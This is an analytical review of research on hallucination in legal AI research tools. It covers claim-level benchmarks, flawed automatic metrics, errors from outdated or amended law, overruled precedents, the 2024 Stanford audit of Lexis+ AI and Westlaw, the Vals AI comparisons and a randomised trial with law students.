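Das and colleagues' benchmark, ClaimRAG-LAW, has 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. A legal expert checked all the questions and answers. Eight systems, each pairing one of two kinds of search with one of four language models, retrieved ten passages per question and wrote an answer. Software split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the reference answer and the retrieved passages. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli analysed these results by answer, question type and user in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026).

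The claim-level rate is the share of claims that neither the reference answer nor the retrieved text supports. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one such claim. On questions about the GDPR, GPT-5 with keyword search had a claim-level rate of 1.5% and an answer-level rate of 20.1%.

The two figures differ so much because the answers were long, with 17.9 claims each on average. If each claim had a 1.5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the share of answers with at least one would be

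1 − 0.985^17.9 ≈ 24%

The actual share of answers with unsupported claims was a little lower because some answers had several. Of the 149 answers, 119 had none, 15 had one, and 15 had between two and five.

Answer length can also hide differences between systems. GPT-4 with embedding search had twice GPT-5's claim-level rate, 3.0%, but the same answer-level rate of 20.1%, because its answers had only 6.9 claims on average. Someone checking every claim would find fewer bad ones per hundred with GPT-5, but someone relying on the whole answer would get a flawed one equally often with either system.

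At the other end, Llama 3.1 8B with embedding search had rates of 9.5% and 48.3% on the GDPR. The language model clearly matters here, unlike in Butler and Butler's experiment, because the four models differ much more in strength.

The 1.5% also covers only one kind of error. The benchmark's other measures account for the rest of GPT-5's claims:

| GPT-5 with keyword search, GDPR | Share of claims |
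|---|---|
| In the reference answer | 49.6% |
| Not in the reference answer, but supported by a relevant passage | 47.5% |
| Not in the reference answer, but supported by an irrelevant passage | 1.4% |
| Supported by neither | 1.5% |

Most of the 47.5% are probably accurate details that the reference answer leaves out. But if the model quotes a real GDPR rule that doesn't apply to the question, that claim also falls in this group, and neither hallucination rate includes it.

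Search quality affected how much the models added from memory. With embedding search, which found less of the needed GDPR text, the share of GPT-5's claims that were correct but absent from the passages rose from 1.6% to 8.6%. The share with no support rose from 1.5% to 5.6%, and its answer-level rate rose from 20.1% to 36.2%. GPT-5 seems to have filled gaps in the passages from memory, more often correctly than not.

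In the civil code results, the same keyword search supplied about 65% of the needed material to Llama and Mixtral, another open model, but more than 90% to GPT-4 and GPT-5. This gap is unexplained, since what a search finds shouldn't depend on which model reads the results. Some of the difference between Llama's answer-level rate on the civil code (45.8%) and GPT-5's (8.3%) may come from Llama receiving worse passages.

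The checking software makes mistakes too. When Das and colleagues compared it with an expert's labels, it failed to recognise 27% of the supported GDPR claims as supported, so some of the 1.5% may be false alarms. It was much worse at spotting claims that contradict the law, finding one of seven on the GDPR and eight of 24 on the civil code. Das and colleagues also report "strict" rates that count only contradictions, but these are not very informative because the checker missed most of the contradictions in this comparison.

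### False premises and different users

One of the GDPR questions asks how the regulation requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but no such requirement exists. A search makes this kind of question tricky because it will return real passages about assessments, none of which is likely to say that there is no registry.

GPT-5 with keyword search made no unsupported claims on ClaimRAG-LAW's false-premise questions, but there were only 13 such questions. Das and colleagues also tested six of the systems on 142 questions written by an outside legal expert. On these, GPT-5 with keyword search made unsupported claims in 30.8% of its answers to false-premise questions about the GDPR and 32.3% of its answers to those about the civil code.

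On the GDPR, all six systems did worse on false-premise questions than on general research questions, though two did so by less than three points. On the civil code, four did worse and two did slightly better. GPT-5 with keyword search was almost as unreliable on general civil code questions (30.8%) as on those with false premises, so false premises alone don't explain its errors there.

The expert's questions also changed the ranking. GPT-4 with embedding search had the lowest answer-level rates, at 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. GPT-5 with keyword search had been the best system on the original civil code questions, but its rates on the expert's questions were 22.5% on the GDPR and 33.8% on the civil code.

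ClaimRAG-LAW also labels each question by who might ask it, whether a legal expert, a civil servant or a member of the public. Das and colleagues conclude that non-experts' questions are particularly hard, but this is true of only some systems. The table shows answer-level rates on the civil code.

| System | Expert | Civil servant | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, keyword search | 26.2% | 72.4% | 80.0% |
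| Llama 3.1 8B, embedding search | 35.9% | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5, keyword search | 11.7% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5, embedding search | 31.1% | 6.9% | 5.7% |

Only Llama with keyword search follows the pattern in this table, and it is one of the combinations with the unexplained retrieval problem. On the GDPR, seven of the eight systems did best on questions from members of the public. Those questions are often simpler, such as what the minimum age for consent is, while the experts' questions need more interpretation. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a person's wording from the difficulty of the question.

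The Canadian benchmark separates the two better because it contains lay and professional versions of similar questions. In the best system from each of three model families, the professional versions led to better-ranked search results but not reliably to better answers. Answer scores rose by about two to three points for two systems and fell by about two points for the third.

### Follow-up questions and web search

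Most of these tests ask a single question, but chatbot users often ask several in a row. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested three-turn conversations. Most of its legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' set, and the rest are new questions based on California bar exams. Another model wrote the follow-up questions, and every prompt required citations. For each model, an automatic judge checked up to 1,500 claims by looking for the cited source and reading it. A claim failed if the source was missing, wrong, or didn't support the claim.

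| Model | Failed legal claims, no web search | Failed legal claims, web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 33.0% |

Web search helped Claude Opus 4.5 but not GPT-5.2, whose small increase could be due to chance. On medical guidelines, by contrast, search cut Claude's failure rate from 85.6% to 29.2%. The rates measure grounding, not correctness. These models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

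In every subject, unsupported claims were far more common than missing or wrong sources. For questions about academic papers, Fan and colleagues found that web search cut Claude's missing or wrong sources from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and its unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's missing or wrong sources fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its unsupported content was still 51.6%. The figures for law may be different, because the models often couldn't open PDF papers, while many court decisions are ordinary web pages. But in both subjects, it is much easier for a search tool to supply a real link than to make the model describe the linked page accurately.

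Failure rates on the legal questions rose as the conversation went on. The model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one, so it can repeat an early mistake. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first reply appeared again later. A lawyer who asks follow-up questions about an invented case may get more answers that treat it as real.

### An automatic score that missed the difference

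Deußer and colleagues tested whether small models that a financial firm can run on its own computers could answer questions about the Abu Dhabi rulebooks. They scored the answers with RePASs, an automatic measure for regulatory questions. As a control, they scored a model given no passages. Its score came within 0.011 of the full retrieval system's, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though its answers misstated duties and cited nothing.

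RePASs has three parts. For each sentence in the answer, software finds the passage sentence that best supports it and estimates the probability that the answer sentence follows from the passage sentence. The support score is the average of these probabilities. A contradiction score works the same way, and a coverage score measures how many of the passages' duties the answer mentions.

This calculation doesn't check for citations, so an answer without any loses no points. It compares the answer only with the retrieved passages, not with a reference answer, and an answer that a model wrote from memory can match those passages well if it is general enough. Almost any rulebook will support a sentence such as "the firm must keep adequate records". Because the software takes the best match from all the passages, a rule for one kind of firm can also count as support for a sentence about another.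 In the tenancy example, Belmar's statute would support "the landlord has 30 days" even if the tenant lived in Arden.

Averaging weakens the effect of a serious error. Suppose nine sentences in an answer each have a support score of 0.9, and a tenth, which gives the wrong deadline, has 0.1. The average is 0.82, which is higher than that of a completely correct answer whose looser wording gets 0.8 for every sentence. The contradiction score would penalise the wrong deadline, but it is also an average. An invented duty that the passages never mention might not lower that score at all, because nothing in them contradicts the duty.

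The coverage score can penalize a model for ignoring irrelevant passages. When a search returns such passages, the duties in them are counted among those the answer should mention. Deußer and colleagues removed low-scoring passages for this reason.

The paper attributes the near-tie between answers with and without documents to the metric, and treats the improvements from its own training as gains in RePASs, not as proof of better grounding. In other such comparisons, too, a small difference may mean that the documents barely helped, or that the score doesn't measure what they improved.

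### Which failures a closed-book test can show

A closed-book test involves no searching or reading, so most of these failures can't occur, such as retrieving passages from the wrong agreement or failing to notice that a provision is missing. A model might still give Belmar's deadline when asked about Arden's, but that error would come from memory, so a better index wouldn't fix it.

Other failures occur with or without retrieved documents. Models accept false premises, as GPT-4 did in Dahl and colleagues' closed-book test. They apply the wrong legal test, add unsupported details to long answers and repeat mistakes from earlier in a conversation. They also cite real authorities for claims those authorities don't support. The Colombian team found this in closed-book answers, and auditors have found it in commercial research tools.

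A closed-book test can therefore point to these shared weaknesses, but not to how common they will be once a model has documents. A retrieved passage might correct a false premise or make it look more plausible. Das and colleagues asked their false-premise questions only with documents, so their results don't show which happened more often.

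## Experiments on law that has changed

An answer can be wrong even when a search returns the right section from the right jurisdiction, if that text wasn't in force on the date that governs the case. A model answering from memory can also use the wrong version, because its training text mixes old and new versions of a rule, often without indicating which applied when, and stops at a cutoff date. A publisher can update a search index on the day a new law takes effect, but if the update deletes the old text, the index no longer holds the rule for disputes that arose before the change.

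### Law on either side of the training cutoff

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested both problems on German federal statutes. An AI model wrote 697 questions, and legal experts accepted 312. Of these, 115 depend on amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, too late for the models in that part of the test to have learned them. In one question, a tenant emails an objection to a notice of termination in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the tenant needed a signed letter, but since then an email has been enough.

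In the other 197 questions, an older version of the law governs. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, but it would have been lawful after an amendment that August.

The models answered from memory, with web search, and with a search limited to the statutes in force on the date in the question. The table shows how often they reached the right conclusion. Its last three rows cover the 113 older-law questions that depend on a single provision.

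| Model and type of question | Memory | Web search | Dated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, law changed after cutoff | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law changed after cutoff | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.2, older law governs | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law governs | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older law governs | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% |

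GPT-5.1's 40% from memory is less impressive than it looks, because none of those answers had fully correct reasoning and many of the questions have only two possible conclusions. But the memory scores may be too low, because the instructions told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if these weren't sufficient, even though the memory test provided none. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of its 115 questions.

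With web search, the models did significantly better on questions set after October 2014 than on older ones. The difference was not significant when the models answered from memory or used dated search, so it probably arises because web searches tend to return the current text. Prior and colleagues found no clear evidence that the models themselves prefer newer law.

In a closed-book test, a model with a later cutoff could answer the tenant's question correctly without being any better at law. Even when a rule changed before the cutoff, the training text may contain few mentions of the new rule and many of the old one, which had been written about for years. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found a similar pattern in medicine. Twelve models were almost always right about recommendations that had changed years before their training. On recent changes, GPT-4o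 was right 76% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 87%, though the recent questions may also have been harder.

### How often the law changes

Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the provisions cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the law as it stood on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited provision had changed or disappeared. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016. The legal answer would change in far fewer cases, because these figures include decisions in which only one cited section was reworded.

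They also checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. In 44 of them, at least some reference answers cite statutes, but only 10 give the date of every question and only nine record which version of a statute the answer relies on. By their count, none grades whether a model used the right version. That count seems slightly too strict, since the list includes the German benchmark, whose AI grader scores this. But most of the 53 cannot detect an answer that cites the right section but applies the wrong version of it.

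A benchmark can also go out of date without anyone noticing. The team built the main part of an earlier benchmark, NitiBench, on the statutes as they stood in 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the law, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage.

### The right section in the wrong version

NitiBench+ includes each cited section as it stood on the date of the decision and as it stands now. In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the 1999 text then in force did not include siblings among the heirs who could receive the money. A 2015 amendment added them. Given the 1999 text, a model produced the same result as the court, but given the 2015 text, the same model produced a result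 in the sister's favor.

The version experiment repeated this comparison on 1,670 cases with 13 open-weight models, each answering every question three times. Every prompt included the decision date and the sections the court had relied on, and only the version of the text varied. The table shows how many points out of 10 the models lost with the current text.

| What has happened to the cited law since | Cases | Average loss |
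|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended, wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amended, rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

The average loss across all the amended cases was 0.25 points. The loss for repealed law was 0.79 points, but it has a different cause. A repealed section has no current text for the models to read in its place, so this figure measures the effect of a missing law rather than a misleading one.

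A small edit to a law can change a rule, but some edits change only the wording. One amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", which removed the protection section 114 had given some buyers. An amendment to the divorce rules replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" but did not change the equal division of property.

The sister's case is unusual because the wrong text reversed the result. Across amended cases, models agreed with the court 57.6% of the time when given the current text and 59.2% when given the text in force at the time. Among answers that agreed with the court, scores rose from 4.83 with the current text to 5.12 with the text in force at the time, so the wrong version mostly weakened the reasoning. The problem hardly showed in the citation score, which fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 where the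 rule had changed. A grader that looked only for the section number would accept both answers to the sister's question.

Even the wrong version of a law was better than no text, as every model scored higher with the current text than from memory when averaged over all the cases. The models that made the best use of documents also lost the most from the wrong version. Muse Glimmer 30B lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, while Pathumma, one of the weakest, lost nothing on amended law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues expect the penalty to grow as models improve. That may not hold for the strongest proprietary models, which this experiment did not include, because a model that has memorized the older text might detect the difference.

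### Whether a model notices that a document is outdated

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 questions whose correct answers have changed, 100 of them about law. One such change came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that required courts to defer to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. For each question that a model had answered correctly from memory, the researchers added one outdated document to the prompt. Llama 3.1 then got 30% of these questions wrong, and Qwen2.5 got 37% wrong. When the researchers told the models to follow the document, the error rates rose to 66% and 75%.

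In 50 other pairs of prompts, the researchers kept the old document and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid in one prompt and outdated in the other. The change of date alone made little difference to the answers, but when the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 pairs, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. Labeling a document with its end date therefore seems much more useful than giving only its publication date, at least for large models of that generation.

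### Searching by date

Another solution is to remove the wrong versions of the law before the model sees them. In the second part of the Thai experiment, the same 13 models searched for the law themselves, first in an index of current text and then in one that software had limited to the law in force on the date of the decision. The dated index raised scores by 0.11 points on amended cases and 0.47 on repealed ones. When the models received the right sections directly, the gains were 0.25 and 0.79.

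The gains were smaller because a model still has to find the section. The 48% success rate mentioned earlier was for the dated index, and the rate for the current index was only 40%. Models that never searched gained nothing, while Muse Glimmer, which searched often, gained 1.51 points on repealed law.

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) reports much better results with French tax law. Ordinary search has trouble telling versions of a tax article apart because often only one figure differs. The standard corporate rate in article 219, for example, was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022. The paper's system finds the article and then picks the version by date. On 209 questions, 11 models using this system gave the right article and figure 98.3% of the time on average, compared with 2.7% when they had only the current text and 3.0% from memory.

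The two low scores are weak evidence of how well models answer French tax questions in general, because Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that no model had answered from memory in four attempts, and removed those whose answer still appeared in the current text. The 98.3% is more informative, but the task was easier than the Thai one because most of the questions name the article and the answer is a single number that the model can copy.

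A date doesn't always determine which law applies. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) gives an example from China's Civil Code. Disputes over events before the Code took effect normally fall under the old law, but the new law applies if the parties made a contract before that date and the dispute is about performance after it. In such a case, a search filtered by contract date would return the wrong rule.

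Some commercial systems already filter by version. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepKnown, which their company runs for people who answer questions about Chinese government rules. For each document, the system records the issuer, the dates, the area covered and any earlier document it replaces. It excludes documents that don't apply before ranking the rest. When these details are uncertain, it only adjusts the ranking instead of excluding documents. The current version of DeepKnown has been live since January 2026 and had 1,126 registered users by September.

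The company tested DeepKnown against Google's Gemini File Search on 200 questions, using the same collection of about 73,000 documents. DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 and Google's service scored 88.1. The two systems also use different models and indexes, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to version handling. Eight of Google's answers scored zero because they were empty or cited nothing, which accounts for up to 4 of the 9.6 points. Wang and colleagues describe several other errors by Google's service, such as giving county figures for a whole city, but trace none of them to an outdated document. Both systems correctly answered the one question they describe that involved an expired guideline.

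Any such filter depends on accurate records. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested models that check whether a cited document is still in force. With a complete record of which documents had been replaced, the models did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries, the models caught far fewer of the affected documents than they had when given only the texts, and they usually didn't flag a problem. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete mostly fixed this for three of the four models, but their false alarms returned.

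### Decisions that later courts overruled

Case law is harder to filter by date because the text of an overruled judgment never changes. The judgment stops being good law because of a later decision, which a search may not return. Legal publishers employ editors to maintain citators, such as Shepard's and KeyCite, which flag cases that later courts have overruled or criticised. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) warns that these services can make mistakes. A flag on the cited case wouldn't have prevented Lexis+ AI's mistake about abortion law, because a different case had been overruled.

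Systems without a citator have no easy substitute for one. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a decision not to search all case law, partly because the results might include cases that were no longer good law. It cites an estimate that appeal courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that researchers have well-understood ways to represent the versions of a statute, but not yet a way to build the effects of later judgments into a search system.

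A model that retrieves the later decision may still misread it. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions and asked which earlier cases each one had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case in 73.3% of the 236 examples, GPT-5 in 71.2%, and the other three models in 33.5% or less. Half of the decisions are longer than 17,600 words, and some overrule more than one case, so models often gave only part of the answer.

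The researchers also named the overruled case and asked the models to confirm that it had been overruled. GPT-5 wrongly answered "no" 55 times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times. Older language was harder for the models to read. On the first task, GPT-5 answered correctly for 82.5% of the decisions since 1954 but only 35.3% of the 17 from before 1882. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

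### Why temporal questions were not harder in the American test

In Legal Research Bench, 66 of the 413 questions depend on whether a rule is still good law or how it has developed. With search tools, the 13 models gave complete answers to 28.7% of these questions, compared with 27.2% of all questions. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. For the 42 questions about whether a precedent is still valid, the 95% confidence interval for complete answers runs from 20.0% to 38.7%.

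The test's design may also have helped the models. The "as of" dates draw attention to time, and the search tools may turn up a later decision or amendment. A question about whether a precedent still stands also makes clear what to check. The other questions also require checking for changes in the law, because a lawyer has to confirm that any authority is still good law before relying on it. In the German question about the blood sample, the only clue that an older law applies is the date of the traffic stop.

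## Audits and trials of commercial legal research tools

Researchers built most of the systems described so far themselves, so they could see and change each part. Publishers of commercial research tools rarely disclose how their tools search or how they process an answer before displaying it. Outsiders can test these tools only by asking questions, as a customer would, and checking the answers.

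### The Stanford audit of 2024

In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers advertised retrieval as a way to stop AI tools from inventing law. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from Lexis+ AI. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters had bought, wrote that its assistant "does not make up facts". Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, found no clear evidence for these claims and set out to test them.

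The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions. On 22 March 2024, before running the test, they preregistered the questions and the plan with an outside registry, which kept them from later choosing the questions that the tools got wrong. They had tried only one of the questions beforehand.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Practice questions for the bar exam; what a court held |
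| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disabled worker's difficult commute |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian "stole" sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a particular opinion |

The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand and marked the answers themselves. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and grounded, incomplete if the tool declined to answer or the answer was correct but ungrounded, and a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. Another marker, who had seen only the written instructions, re-marked a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them.

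| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Thomson Reuters owns the second and third products. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points for a rate of 17% and six or seven for 33%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw.

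Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, mainly because it left most questions without a full answer. It searches only guides and articles written by Thomson Reuters' editors, not cases and statutes. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, hallucinations made up about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

The researchers also put the questions to GPT-4 with no documents. It hallucinated 43% of the time, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review on a website for legal researchers. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4 too, so the ten-point difference gives a rough idea of how much retrieval helped. But the researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to make more false statements, and they couldn't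 see what instructions Thomson Reuters gave the Westlaw tool.

Answer length also affected the results. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, making Lexis+ AI's answers as long as Westlaw's would raise its hallucination rate from 21% to about 31%, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

### What caused the errors

The three products list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare these documents with the answers and work out the likely causes of each hallucination. Some hallucinations had more than one cause.

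| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

When retrieval was poor, the tool had often failed to identify the legal issue. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on negligence law. Lexis+ AI relied on inapplicable authority when it answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines.

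Faulty reasoning could make an answer wrong even when the search had worked. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited only described an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant.

These percentages are shares of each product's own hallucinations, and Westlaw had about twice as many as Lexis+ AI, roughly 67 to 34. In numbers of answers, poor retrieval contributed to about 13 of Westlaw's hallucinations and 16 of Lexis+ AI's, while faulty reasoning contributed to about 41 and 10, respectively. So Westlaw's search seems to have been about as good as Lexis+ AI's, and most of the difference in hallucinations came from how the tool used what it found. Butler and Butler's later experiment suggested the opposite.

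False premises caused few of the errors. Lexis+ AI, for example, corrected a question's assumption that careless government action can violate the right to due process. Accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions, but the marking was more lenient. On these questions alone, an answer counted as correct if the tool declined to answer and mentioned that it had found no relevant sources.

The audit also found a problem that a test of the underlying model would have missed. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product wrote the text first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw's citator had marked with a red flag. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the citations removed the link that would have shown readers the case was overruled, while its rule stayed in the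 answer.

### The publishers' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that critics called the comparison unfair. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't meant for researching cases and statutes, and that Westlaw's tool was the right one for that. When a law firm's head of knowledge services asked Westlaw's tool the question about Justice Ginsburg that had misled Ask Practical Law AI, the tool corrected the mistake.

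Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. He said this illustrated the study's point about lack of transparency. The company then granted access, and the researchers ran the questions on it in late May. The Westlaw tool answered accurately more often than Ask Practical Law AI, but its hallucination rate was nearly twice as high.

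Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded in a Thomson Reuters post that the company's internal tests showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each result, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask. He doesn't list the company's test questions in the post or explain what counted as accurate, so outsiders can't check the figure.

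Each result could be right for a different set of questions. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. They chose difficult questions because those call for research, and because the publishers' claims didn't exclude them. Only the publishers know what customers usually ask. But hallucination rates were also high on the general research questions, so the unusual ones can't explain the whole difference.

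The two sides also disagreed about what a hallucination is. Dahn had said in an interview that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", but he meant invented cases and statutes. LexisNexis likewise said its promise covered only linked citations, which lead to real documents. But when the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it credited him with a real opinion written by another judge.

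LexisNexis objected that the researchers had never contacted it, that it had found a much lower rate in its own analysis, and that it had released an improved version in late April, after the test. It also used the results in its marketing. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised an accuracy rate more than three times that of Thomson Reuters' product, which in this comparison was Ask Practical Law AI.

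By August 2024 Thomson Reuters was making more modest claims. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, wrote that errors are hard to eliminate even with retrieval, and that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained an error.

### A comparison with lawyers in 2025

The Stanford rates apply to the products as they were in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI's answers changed even during the testing. LLRX still listed the rates in February 2026, with a warning that exact percentages go out of date within months.

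Vals AI, the company behind Legal Research Bench, published a newer comparison, *VLAIR* (2025). It covers three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, along with ChatGPT, which searched the web by default. In July 2025 each product answered 200 questions about US law that large law firms helped write. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions, using any resources except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

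LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and the lawyers scored 71%. For authoritativeness, which measures whether an answer cites relevant and valid sources, the legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%. The overall score weights accuracy at 50%, authoritativeness at 40%, and clarity and presentation at 10%. The products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%.

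Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, with two points for a correct conclusion that had minor errors or omissions. An accuracy score of 80% is therefore the share of available points earned, not the share of answers that were right. A product could reach 80% with perfect answers to 80% of the questions and worthless answers to the rest, or with perfect answers to 40% and minor flaws in the other 60%. LLRX concludes from these scores that roughly one response in five contains errors, but the true share could be much higher.

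ChatGPT's web search gave it an advantage on questions that needed the latest information, the only type on which it scored higher than the legal products for authoritativeness. In eight cases it reported that it couldn't find the right documents, but it sometimes answered from memory anyway and earned partial credit. The score for a product with search can therefore include some closed-book answers.

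The lawyers may have scored lower partly because they wrote less. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, they gave a short answer that didn't explain the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products scored at least 80%. But when a question about California law mentioned a "sponsor" and a "broker", the lawyers recognised that it concerned the sale of securities and scored 100%. Some of the products treated it as a question about real estate, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

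Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Vals AI reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers' wins were by an average of 9 points. Those figures would put the products about 21 points ahead overall, but their actual lead was between five and nine points. The margins may have been calculated differently, so the overall scores are safer to rely on.

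The test also made the research easier by specifying which jurisdiction's law to search. One question named the wrong jurisdiction by accident, and the lawyers and three of the four products caught the error. Vals AI left that question out of the results. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower, though ChatGPT's didn't fall.

LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the largest publishers, chose not to take part. vLex, which makes the research tool Vincent AI, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools. At least one participant was a Vals AI customer. Vals AI also lets any company withdraw before the results come out, so companies can keep poor scores private, and the published scores may overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Its later Legal Research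 Bench tests models with Vals AI's own search tools rather than commercial products, so neither test updates the 2024 rates for Lexis+ AI or Westlaw.

### A randomised trial with law students

Audits check a tool's output, but clients and courts receive the work a lawyer produces with its help. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues studied that work in a randomised trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026; first released as a working paper in March 2025). They recruited 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, nearly all in their second or third year, and trained them to use the tools.

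Each student completed six assignments in October 2024: a client email, a legal memo, an analysis of a complaint, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate, and a letter about whether a ban on working for competitors was enforceable. They did two with Vincent AI (which retrieves legal sources), two with OpenAI's o1-preview (a reasoning model without retrieval), and two without AI. The researchers randomised which assignments each student did with which tool, and the graders didn't know which tool a student had used.

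| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on the four assignments that improved | 8% to 15% higher | 10% to 28% higher |
| Time, on five of the six assignments | 14% to 37% less | 12% to 28% less |

The ranges come from LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Both tools mainly made the work clearer, better organised and more professional, and o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither improved the quality of the nondisclosure agreement. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported an earlier trial in which GPT-4 brought large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

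Higher-quality work didn't necessarily contain fewer legal mistakes. Vincent AI barely changed accuracy in most assignments and lowered it in one, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. The students thought o1-preview was better for speed and Vincent AI better for quality, which didn't quite match the results.

The graders found three hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI, 11 with o1-preview, and four without AI. Each student did two assignments in each condition, so that is about one hallucination for every 85 pieces of work with Vincent AI, 23 with o1-preview, and 64 without AI. These figures aren't comparable with the Stanford rates, which also count misgrounded answers.

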